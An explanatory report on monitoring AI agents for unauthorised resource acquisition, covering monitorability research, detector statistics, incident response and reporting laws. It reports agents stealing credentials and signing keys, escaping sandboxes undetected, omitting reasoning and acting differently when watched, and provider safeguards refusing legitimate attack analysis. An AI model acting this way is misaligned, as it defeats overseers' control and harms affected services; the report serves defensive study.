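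Some newer models already reveal less in their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI compared three types of monitor, each with access to different information. One type sees only the inputs and the written reasoning, so its detection rate measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI ran the tests with and without incentives for the model to evade monitoring.

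### AISI's measurements

On 2 December, AISI reported broader evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The figures below come from an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

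One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put the limit at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of eight minutes to an hour. Astra's limit was hard to measure because it solved nearly all the tasks in that set.

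A monitor looking for resource acquisition may therefore find nothing useful in an agent's reasoning, even when it can read all of it. An agent needs much less thought to use a key in a nearby file than to solve a 40-minute mathematics problem. However, the test measured ability, so it does not show how often models leave out reasoning about unauthorised actions in ordinary work.

AISI also instructed models to omit certain content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, this test also doesn't show how common the behaviour is in normal use. The Stack reports that AISI's earlier review of Astra found that the model had greater control over what appears in its reasoning.

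In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent. The newest model in the test, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent.

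凤凰网 adds that the 45 per cent excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, which made up 64 per cent of all its runs. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest sandbox. The other 55 per cent includes attempts that failed as well as those the monitor caught, so the 45 per cent is not the monitor's miss rate. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the cases in which escape required the most complex actions.

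Models may also behave differently when they suspect somebody is watching. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Results from testing a monitor may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

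AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The July compromise of Hugging Face fits that description because it took days and thousands of actions. Acquiring a single extra key may not, so it is worth keeping narrow permissions and decoy credentials alongside a transcript monitor.

### Cost, delay and privacy

Suppose it costs two cents for a model to read one finished transcript. The company with ten million sessions a month would pay $200,000 a month to review them all. Checking every action beforehand can cost much more. If a session has 50 calls of equal length and the monitor rereads the whole transcript before each one, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 calls' worth of text instead of 50. At the same price per word, the monthly bill would be about $5 million. The company could reduce this by reusing the monitor's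 earlier work on the same text or by showing the monitor only recent steps, although that might leave out the instruction that explains a request.

Checking only the calls that could add resources or access is much cheaper. If two of the 50 calls request a key or a machine, two full readings cost at most $400,000 a month. At two seconds per check, this would also add only four seconds to a session, instead of 100 for checking all 50 calls. But the company has to know in advance which calls matter, and OpenAI's agents often gained access through calls that were supposed to fetch software packages.

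Reviewing transcripts afterwards does not slow the agent down, but it can come too late. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor that waited for a run to end could have been more than a day behind. At Hugging Face, agents posted live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of production data. A monitor can instead read long runs in parts while they are in progress. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's coding monitor reviewed actions after they happened, but that lower latency could eventually allow checks beforehand.

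Monitoring also gives another system access to the sensitive material in transcripts. If the monitor runs at an outside provider, that material leaves the company. The company could run the monitor on its own machines, probably with a less capable model, or remove sensitive details first. If it replaces each key with a consistent label, the monitor can still follow that key across sessions. Human reviewers may only need to see the flagged steps and the instructions behind them. Staff should know that the monitor reads their conversations.

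### Agents outside the monitor's reach

OpenAI's coding monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of the company's internal coding traffic, but the incidents of May and July happened in research workloads, which OpenAI says were not the focus of its monitoring. Two months after the company reported no alerts at the highest level, agents elsewhere in its systems were using strangers' access tokens. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation of its leading models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

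Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare cases, because a company that reviews a random 10 per cent of its runs has a 90 per cent chance of missing an incident that occurs in only one run. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among three changes AISI made after its own incident, before resuming its highest-risk tests.

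monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test what they claim about their monitors. The claims include that monitors cover all internal uses, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. The last of these matters because developers often build monitors from their own models. A monitor from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots or, in a worse case, help to conceal its actions. Using several different models reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but each additional model adds to the cost and can raise its own false alarms.

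The shop can check the monitor's coverage without relying on any model's judgement by comparing the cloud log with the sessions the monitor has reviewed. Requests from an agent's identity that match no reviewed transcript would mean the monitor is missing some activity, such as a test script that an engineer runs on a laptop.

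## Measuring what a monitor misses

Comparing the cloud log with reviewed transcripts shows which sessions a monitor has read, but not whether it missed anything in them. False alarms are easier to measure because reviewers check each alarm and can count the false ones. To calculate the false alarm rate, the company also needs the number of harmless sessions. If ten sessions in ten million are real cases, it can use the total number of sessions instead, with an error of only one part in a million.

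Reviewers cannot calculate the detection rate from the alarms alone, because it depends on the number of real cases, including those nobody noticed. A missed case looks like any other session without an alarm. If the monitor catches nine cases in a month, there may have been nine, ten or ninety, for a detection rate of 100, 90 or 10 per cent. The alarms and the reviewers' workload would be the same in all three situations.

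### How much a few cases can prove

Suppose a monitor misses a share m of real cases, and a company tests it on n independent cases. The probability that it misses none is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 30 cases and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 10 per cent. A single miss raises the limit considerably.

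| Cases tested | Highest miss rate allowed after no misses | Highest miss rate allowed after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

By the same formula, showing a false-alarm rate below one in a million requires roughly three million harmless sessions without an alarm. The company with ten million sessions a month has that many in nine days. At ten real cases a month, collecting 300 would take two and a half years, even if somebody could identify every one.

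These limits assume independent cases, so thirty versions of one script that differ only in file names are closer to one case than to thirty.

Published error margins can also look too precise. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a monitor that OpenAI formerly used. The monitor missed none of the roughly 125 staged cases in one set, and the published 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from zero to zero. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling their results, which cannot produce a miss if the results contain none. By the formula above, the miss rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent, or higher because the set included repeated attempts at the same tasks.

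### Planted cases

A planted case is an unauthorised acquisition that a company stages itself, so it knows what the monitor should have found. The web shop could have a test agent issue an unapproved key with no permissions, in a separate account, during a backup repair. Before the test, the shop should finalise the monitor and its threshold, and decide how quickly an alarm must come to count as a detection. Anthropic did find its January incident, but only seven months later, when it was much too late to intervene.

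Each planted case should have a harmless counterpart, such as an approved key replacement by the same agent. If the monitor flags both, it is reacting to new keys rather than to the missing approval.

Planted cases can also test the people who handle alarms. METR's framework for assessing monitoring, which Griffin and colleagues summarise, separates four questions: which agents the monitors cover, whether agents can break the monitors, whether attacks can go undetected by the monitors, and whether people can overlook attacks that the monitors flag. If a monitor covers 90 per cent of real cases, flags 90 per cent of those it covers, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those it flags, the company catches about 65 per cent of real cases, although a test of the monitor alone would give 90 per cent.

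The company should leave planted cases out of its figures for alarm precision. Adding 30 of them to a month with ten real cases quadruples the base rate. For the monitor with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, precision would appear to rise from 47 to 78 per cent, although the monitor had not changed.

The greatest weakness of planted cases is that they only stand in for real ones. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) points out that before a developer deploys an agent, it has no real examples of that agent's misconduct in use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published results based on fabricated examples. Griffin and colleagues found that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of such cases, depending on how they produced the cases. A developer that tested its monitor on only the easiest version could have concluded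 that the monitor was almost perfect.

Griffin and colleagues give three reasons why a measured miss rate may not apply to real use. Evaluators produce the transcripts differently than the deployed agent would, the test environment may not resemble the real one, and real misconduct may not resemble the harmful tasks evaluators thought of.

Some staged transcripts also contain traces of the staging. For example, an agent told to complete a "side task" may use that phrase in its reasoning. The monitor is not given the instruction, so the side task appears unrequested, and the monitor often quotes the phrase when it raises an alarm. A real case would probably not contain this clue. Other traces make a monitor less likely to raise an alarm, so staged tests can underestimate or overestimate how much it misses.

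Real incidents can also have features that planted cases lack. Claude Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test that had produced this kind of reasoning, and no evaluation had revealed the weakness before the incident.

One response is to plant cases harder than any a company expects, so that the real miss rate should be lower than the measured one. But if the monitor does badly, its developer can dismiss the result as unrealistic, and if the cases are milder, nobody can be sure they are hard enough. Griffin and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. Planted cases can still provide good evidence that a monitor fails, since one that misses a plain, realistic case needs fixing. They are also useful for comparing two versions of a monitor, though an improvement on those cases may not carry over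 to others.

### Replaying past incidents

Replaying recorded incidents avoids the problem of invented behaviour, because an agent actually acted that way. Besides the difficulties with hindsight, there are very few incidents to replay. If a monitor caught all four of Anthropic's evaluation incidents, its miss rate could still be as high as 53 per cent by the formula. That figure also assumes the four are a random sample of incidents, but they all occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

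A past incident also shows how an earlier model behaved, and its successor may behave differently. Griffin and colleagues add that recordings of the current model in a more secure setting may not match its intended use. They suspect that testing in advance whether monitors would catch the most dangerous attacks may mean working without representative real examples.

Replays are more useful for checking that a monitor has not become worse. A company can replay every known incident whenever it changes the monitor's model, instructions or threshold. If the new version misses an incident that the old one caught, the company knows that the monitor has become worse at detecting that incident, even if the collection is small.

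### Comparing monitors

Comparing two monitors that use different evidence can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose that over a year a cloud-log detector finds 12 real cases and a transcript monitor finds ten, with six in common. The log detector found six of the transcript monitor's ten cases, or 60 per cent. If it also finds 60 per cent of all cases, its 12 imply a total of 20. Together the monitors found 16 different cases, so about four remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches.

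The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose there were 40 cases, 20 noisy and 20 quiet, and neither monitor could detect a quiet one. The counts of 12, ten and six could be the same, but the log detector's true detection rate would be 30 per cent, and the two monitors would have missed 24 cases instead of four.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's coding monitor flagged every case that employees had reported. This calculation would therefore imply that the monitor had missed nothing, which would be misleading if employees also tended to miss quiet cases.

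### Searching again later

A later search can find cases that a monitor missed. Anthropic's search in July found three of the four incidents now known, so it found at most 75 per cent of all incidents, known and unknown. A company can also run an improved monitor over old logs and count the additional cases it finds as misses by the old one. This count is a minimum because the improved monitor misses cases too.

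Detection rates based on later searches also look too high for recent months. A missed case from last month has had less time to come to light than one from last year, so last month's rate may fall as more missed cases are found. Companies should therefore measure each month's rate after the same interval, such as six months after the month ends.

Checking random sessions by hand works badly for rare events. Reading 1,000 sessions that raised no alarm takes about 167 hours. If the monitor missed one case in ten million sessions, the sample has a one in 10,000 chance of containing it. If the reviewers find nothing, the formula gives only an upper limit on real cases of 0.3 per cent of the sessions without alarms, which could still be 30,000 cases a month.

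Reviewers are more likely to find a missed case if they sample from a narrower group of sessions. If 20,000 sessions a month create a key, a random sample of 1,000 of them has a 5 per cent chance of including a particular missed case. However, the sample provides no evidence about cases that involve other resources, or about agents that use a key somebody else created.

### Activity that resembles the baseline

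Intrusion-detection research since the early 2000s has found that detection rates can fall far below those measured on ordinary attacks when attackers make their activity resemble the baseline. "Blending" refers to both this deliberate resemblance and accidental resemblance, which is common with agents because they use the same tools for authorised and unauthorised work. The maintenance agent, for example, didn't have to disguise its request for a spare key because issuing keys was already part of its job.

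Security teams have long faced the same problem with intruders who use the tools already installed on a system, which is called living off the land. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written by the US cybersecurity agency with US and foreign partners, says there is no foolproof way to prevent or detect it. CISA's red teams, which test organisations by attacking them with permission, often use such tools, and defenders rarely detect them. This is worrying evidence because a red-team exercise tests a whole organisation with a planted case, although the guidance gives no detection rate and many of the organisations had obvious weaknesses.

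CISA found that many organisations had no baselines, so their analysts could not tell what was unusual. Others had not adjusted their detectors and received more alerts than they could handle. Service accounts and security scanners made this worse, because they routinely do things that look suspicious and filled the logs with entries nobody had categorised. CISA also found security teams working separately from the IT staff who knew what normal activity looked like. At the web shop, the engineers who assign the agent's tasks know what normal activity looks like, so the people who design the monitor should consult them.

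CISA recommends keeping detailed logs in a central store that nobody can rewrite, continually updating baselines, and searching the logs for activity that raised no alert. It also advises recording who may use each administrative tool and alerting when anyone else uses it.

Blending into normal traffic may be less of an obstacle to detecting agents than to detecting human intruders, because agents leave fuller records. A transcript can show that a routine-looking key request had nothing to do with the task. Most of the recorded incidents were also easy to notice, though subtle ones are less likely to be recorded.

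Because agents' tasks change, their baselines are so broad that almost any request resembles something legitimate. Some tests also depend on the agent choosing to misbehave, but models may suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered this possibility in AISI's test. If that suspicion changes a model's behavior, the cases collected may not resemble those in ordinary work. Transcripts written by evaluators avoid this problem but may not be realistic.

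A single detection rate can hide the effect of blending. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of noisy cases and 20 per cent of quiet ones. In a test with 80 noisy cases and 20 quiet ones, it catches 80 per cent of all cases. If the proportions are reversed in real traffic, it catches only 35 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions, so reporting the two rates separately is better than averaging them.

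### Faults in test data

Researchers often test detectors on public datasets, many of which contain artificial traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examines one that simulates the spread of the Mirai malware over 119 minutes, on a network of three PCs and nine connected devices. The infection was so conspicuous that a simple statistical rule did better than a deep-learning detector at low false-alarm rates. The attack would probably have been a tiny part of real traffic.

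A detector may also learn patterns that exist only because of how its dataset was made. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) found that a model recognised attacks on web pages surprisingly well from records that did not include the pages' content. Campos suspects that the model had learned a side effect of how the dataset's creators staged the attacks, such as the timing of the traffic.

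#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a detector is trained with information that it would not have in use. One attack can produce thousands of similar records, so splitting the data at random puts records from the same attack in both the training and test sets. The detector then only has to recognise near-copies of records it was trained on.

Campos measured the effect on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset. When Campos split the data randomly, the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.997. When Campos kept whole attack campaigns out of the training data, the best score was 0.596, and that detector missed more than half of the attack records.

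Leakage probably does not explain the whole difference. On a version of the dataset with corrected labels and traffic records, the best score was 0.949 even with whole campaigns held out, so errors in the original data may account for much of the poor result. The strict test was also harder because some of the held-out attacks used tools that were absent from the training data.

A detector that performs well on one network may perform poorly on another. Campos trained detectors on the 2017 dataset and tested them on its 2018 successor. One type detected 68 per cent of attack records and another only 24 per cent, although the attacks in both datasets used largely the same tools. A company that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own traffic.

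For agents, all the transcripts from one incident should go into either the training set or the test set. OpenAI's agents in July shared a message board, so dividing their transcripts randomly would put the same messages in both sets. The test period should also come after the training period. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) found that the training data for MAGIC, a detector that uses provenance graphs, included events from after its test period.

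Moon and colleagues also found four published detectors whose developers had used the correct answers for the test data to choose a model or a threshold. When they removed such choices from four set-ups, a score for how precisely the detectors found attacks fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors' ranking did not change, so a comparison can identify the best detector and still exaggerate how good it is.

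#### What the score counts

ThreaTrace, another provenance detector, had a reported precision of 0.938 on one dataset, but fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms (seven of 994) were about items labelled as part of an attack. The scoring method gave credit for labelled items near an alarm and ignored false alarms near a labelled item. Some of the other alarms may still have given an analyst useful leads, but the reported precision does not measure the share of alarms that were about labelled items.

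The choice of labels can matter just as much. MAGIC's precision on the same dataset was 0.944 with one set of labels and below 0.001 with another, even though its alarms were identical. Moon and colleagues do not decide which labels are right. For covert acquisition, a company would need to write down what each agent is allowed to do before anyone labels the test cases.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compares several learned detectors with a simple list of the program names and locations seen during training. On four datasets, flagging anything not on the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures. The attacks in those datasets evidently brought unfamiliar programs with them. An agent that misuses its usual tools would not, so a high score on such data is weak evidence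 that a detector would catch it. On the one dataset with richer and more varied descriptions of activity, a more complex detector outperformed the other learned detectors.

#### Base rates and thresholds

Attacks make up about a fifth of the records in CIC-IDS2017. A detector with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would have a precision of 99.5 per cent on that dataset. At the company with ten million sessions, the same rates gave a precision of 0.09 per cent. A test can include extra attacks to measure the detection rate, but the company then has to recalculate precision for its own base rate.

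The amount of harmless data can also determine the false-alarm rate by accident. Some detectors set their threshold at the highest score in a sample of N harmless events. If later harmless events come from the same distribution, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding that threshold. With a sample of 10,000 harmless sessions, the company would get about 1,000 false alarms a month, whatever rate it had intended. When Moon and colleagues reduced the sample for one detector, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, with no change to the detector or the test data.

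A larger sample lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the threshold, so the detector may miss more real cases. The company should therefore measure false alarms and missed cases at the same threshold, and repeat both measurements when the agents or their tasks change.

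## Investigating an alert and stopping the agent

An alert only helps if somebody acts on it. The responder has to find out which agent triggered it, whether anyone authorised the request, and what access the agent still has.

### One alert at the web shop

Suppose the maintenance agent issues the spare key at 10:00, during the backup repair. At 10:20 another session uses the key to start three machines, and at 10:25 the monitor raises an alarm.

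The responder first confirms which agent and task are involved. The cloud log gives the key's identifier, and the provenance record links the key to the backup repair and the second session. Stopping a session can delete its temporary files, so the responder copies the transcripts and the agent's working folder beforehand.

The shop's list of approved changes doesn't include a new key. The agent's explanation is not enough, because the agent may be wrong about what it was allowed to do, so the responder asks the engineer who requested the repair. The engineer never asked for a key, and nobody knows what the machines are for.

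The responder pauses both sessions before disabling the key, because an agent whose key stops working may look for another, as some did in Lim and Neo's test. The three machines keep running without the key, so the responder copies their disks and then shuts them down.

The next step is to find everything the agents obtained with the key. If a logged request created a second key, the responder has to trace that key too, and continue until a search finds nothing new. Suppose one of the machines had logged in to a courier company's system with a token that did not belong to the shop. The shop should tell the courier which token the machine used, when, and from which address. The courier can then revoke the token and search its own logs.

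The same alert could be a false alarm. The engineer may have approved the key because the old one had expired, and asked for three machines to test the backup, but forgotten to record either approval. In that case the responder re-enables the key, resumes the sessions and adds the approvals to the record. If the responder had deleted the key instead of disabling it, that night's backup might have failed. The shop should also make approvals easier to record, rather than stop monitoring keys issued during repairs, because then it would miss the next real case.

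The engineer must have given the approval before the agent acted. If the engineer only decides at 10:40 that the key is harmless, the alarm was correct, even if the shop keeps the key.

### OpenAI's revised rules

A correct alert will not stop an agent if the people who investigate it don't intervene. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a port sweep to an evaluation and let the activity continue. Identifying the source did not establish whether the agents were allowed to run the sweep.

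Some outside experts harshly criticized OpenAI's response. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package server but did not add enough monitoring to detect further attempts. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, so outsiders have little independent evidence about either.

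OpenAI has since connected its transcript monitors to a system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The company expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false.

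This puts the burden of proof on those who want the run to continue, and it limits how long an inconclusive investigation can delay a decision. Under the same limits, responders unable to dismiss the 12:03 alert on 19 July would have paused the activity by 13:03. Agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, and responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because responders could have treated the hacking test as proof that the alarm was false. The rule works only if "false" means that somebody had authorised the activity. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders saw signs of both on 27 June, so such a list would have made the alert harder for them to dismiss.

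IANS recommends deciding in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident and what actions to take to isolate the agent. OpenAI is specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If this hasn't been decided, an engineer on call at night may hesitate to stop another team's expensive experiment.

### Weighing a wrong pause against delay

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a pause would prevent in a real case, and C the cost of pausing harmless work. A pause is worthwhile on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

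p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a wrong pause costs the shop $200 and a correct one prevents a loss of $5,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 4 per cent chance of being real. Disabling only the new key might cost $5 if the alarm is false and prevent a loss of $2,000 if it is real, so it would be worthwhile at a chance of just 0.25 per cent.

In the earlier example with ten million sessions, only 0.9 per cent of alarms were real when the false-alarm rate was 1 in 10,000. At that rate and with these costs, the company should automatically disable the key after each alarm but not pause the agent. If a quick check then finds no approval, the alarm is much more likely to be real, and a pause may be justified. When the false-alarm rate was 1 in 100,000, 8 per cent of alarms were real, which is enough to justify pausing the agent immediately.

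L should include losses to outsiders, because a company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to act. Much of the harm from OpenAI's slow response, for example, fell on Hugging Face.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This is a poor guide to the effect of pausing one run after one alert. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that it had also judged its unreleased Astra model to pose a critical cybersecurity risk. Pausing a single evaluation is much less disruptive, because the company can usually run it again. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a live database could do real damage, so the operator should decide beforehand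 where such jobs can stop safely.

OpenAI's limits allow 30 minutes each for notification and investigation, so up to an hour can still pass between the first sign and a pause. At Hugging Face, agents shared live credentials within half an hour of first obtaining production data. OpenAI is therefore working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Automatic shutdowns would be faster, but each false alarm would stop a run before anyone could dismiss it, so the monitor would need a lower false-alarm rate.

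### Access that survives a revoked key

Revoking a key stops further use of it, but an agent may already have used it to create an account, start a machine or obtain another credential. After OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, agents were back on the internet within three days.

A stolen signing key is harder to deal with than a stolen credential. A service uses the key to mark the credentials it issues as genuine, so anyone who has the key can make new ones. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents stole the package server's signing key and used it to create administrator credentials. Revoking one of these would have achieved little, because the agents could have made another.

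Stopping the agents that stole the key would not have ended the access either, because earlier agents had left the key material and the necessary code in files on the server. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used those files. Responders therefore have to remove what agents leave behind and replace the signing key. Replacing it invalidates legitimate credentials signed with the old key, so other programs may stop working until they receive new ones.

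OpenAI's clean-up shows how far access can spread. Responders removed the 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. They eventually removed the package server from the research environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another, little-used version.

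Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The precaution was sensible because responders can't be sure they have found every credential an agent saw. According to noze, agents there had also obtained a signing key and used it to issue themselves short-lived credentials.

### Sorting signals and reconstructing 17,600 actions

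Hugging Face used language models to sort the security signals that revealed the intrusion and then to investigate it. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to the company's account, quoted by Schneier, the responders matched these logs with Hugging Face's platform logs to work out what the agents had done, and grouped about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters.

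Analysis agents went through the full log, built a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. A person spending one minute on each action would have needed almost 300 hours to read the log.

According to Fortune, most of the agent's actions failed, so their number exaggerated the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said that every destructive cloud request the agent made was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. An investigator who looked only at the names of the requests could wrongly conclude that the agent had deleted things, so the investigator also needs each request's settings and result.

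Fast analysis can still be inaccurate, and METR found that the AI agents it used to analyse the same incident were often unreliable. If a model leaves a credential off its list, responders may not revoke it. The shop could compare the list with the cloud provider's record of every key issued during the period, which does not depend on a model's reading of the logs.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading models through their providers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and other attack data. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that the safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own systems. This also kept the attack data and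 the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face does not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. If a provider lifted them for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. A provider could approve known security teams in advance, but SANS warns that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." That advice is sound for a company that can afford the hardware to run a model. A small web shop may have to get help from a security firm that already has one tested.

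### When two organisations hold the evidence

When an agent uses a stolen credential, the targeted service may detect the attack without knowing who is responsible. The agent's operator has the transcript but may not know an attack occurred. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position for several days in July.

The link emerged almost by accident, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

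OpenAI might have linked its agents to the attack sooner. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it knew from the public disclosure that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, and it had been running agents in hacking tests that week. Searching its agents' transcripts and network logs for Hugging Face's name would probably have revealed the connection. Any company that runs many agents could routinely do such a search when a service reports an attack by an unidentified agent.

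The first notice to an affected service can omit a full explanation, because the service mainly needs the credential's identifier, the times and network addresses, and a person to contact. The sender should leave out the secret part of the credential and avoid any channel the agents may be able to read.

In another case, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Early notice gives the recipient a chance to limit the damage while the investigation continues, and any errors in it can be corrected later.

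### Reporting duties in late 2026

Governments also want to hear about such incidents, but most laws cover only the most serious ones. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out. The main reporting requirements come from three US states and the EU, and apply to developers of advanced models.

| Law | Event to report | Deadline | Status |
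|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |

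The three state laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. An agent that quietly takes credentials will rarely meet that standard. According to Mission Local, a California official told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face compromise "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California for a stronger law.

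OpenAI reported the compromise to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the company had to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear because the compromise caused no deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

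The US government began to act in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. NIST and two other agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Australia's proposed national rules could also require reports of "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026).

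GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Most recorded cases of covert acquisition happened in those settings. However, requiring reports of every near miss could overwhelm regulators, as false alarms overwhelm security teams. A narrower rule would require a report whenever an agent uses an outsider's credential or enters an outsider's system. That rule would still have covered OpenAI's use of exposed tokens in May.

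Reports to a regulator do not necessarily help other companies. New York exempts them from its public records law, which may encourage developers to be candid but prevents others from learning from them. GovAI found that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. GovAI recommends that governments require such sharing, specify which data developers must preserve, and test legal protection for companies that report early. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena also argue that the July compromise shows that better information-sharing requirements are needed.

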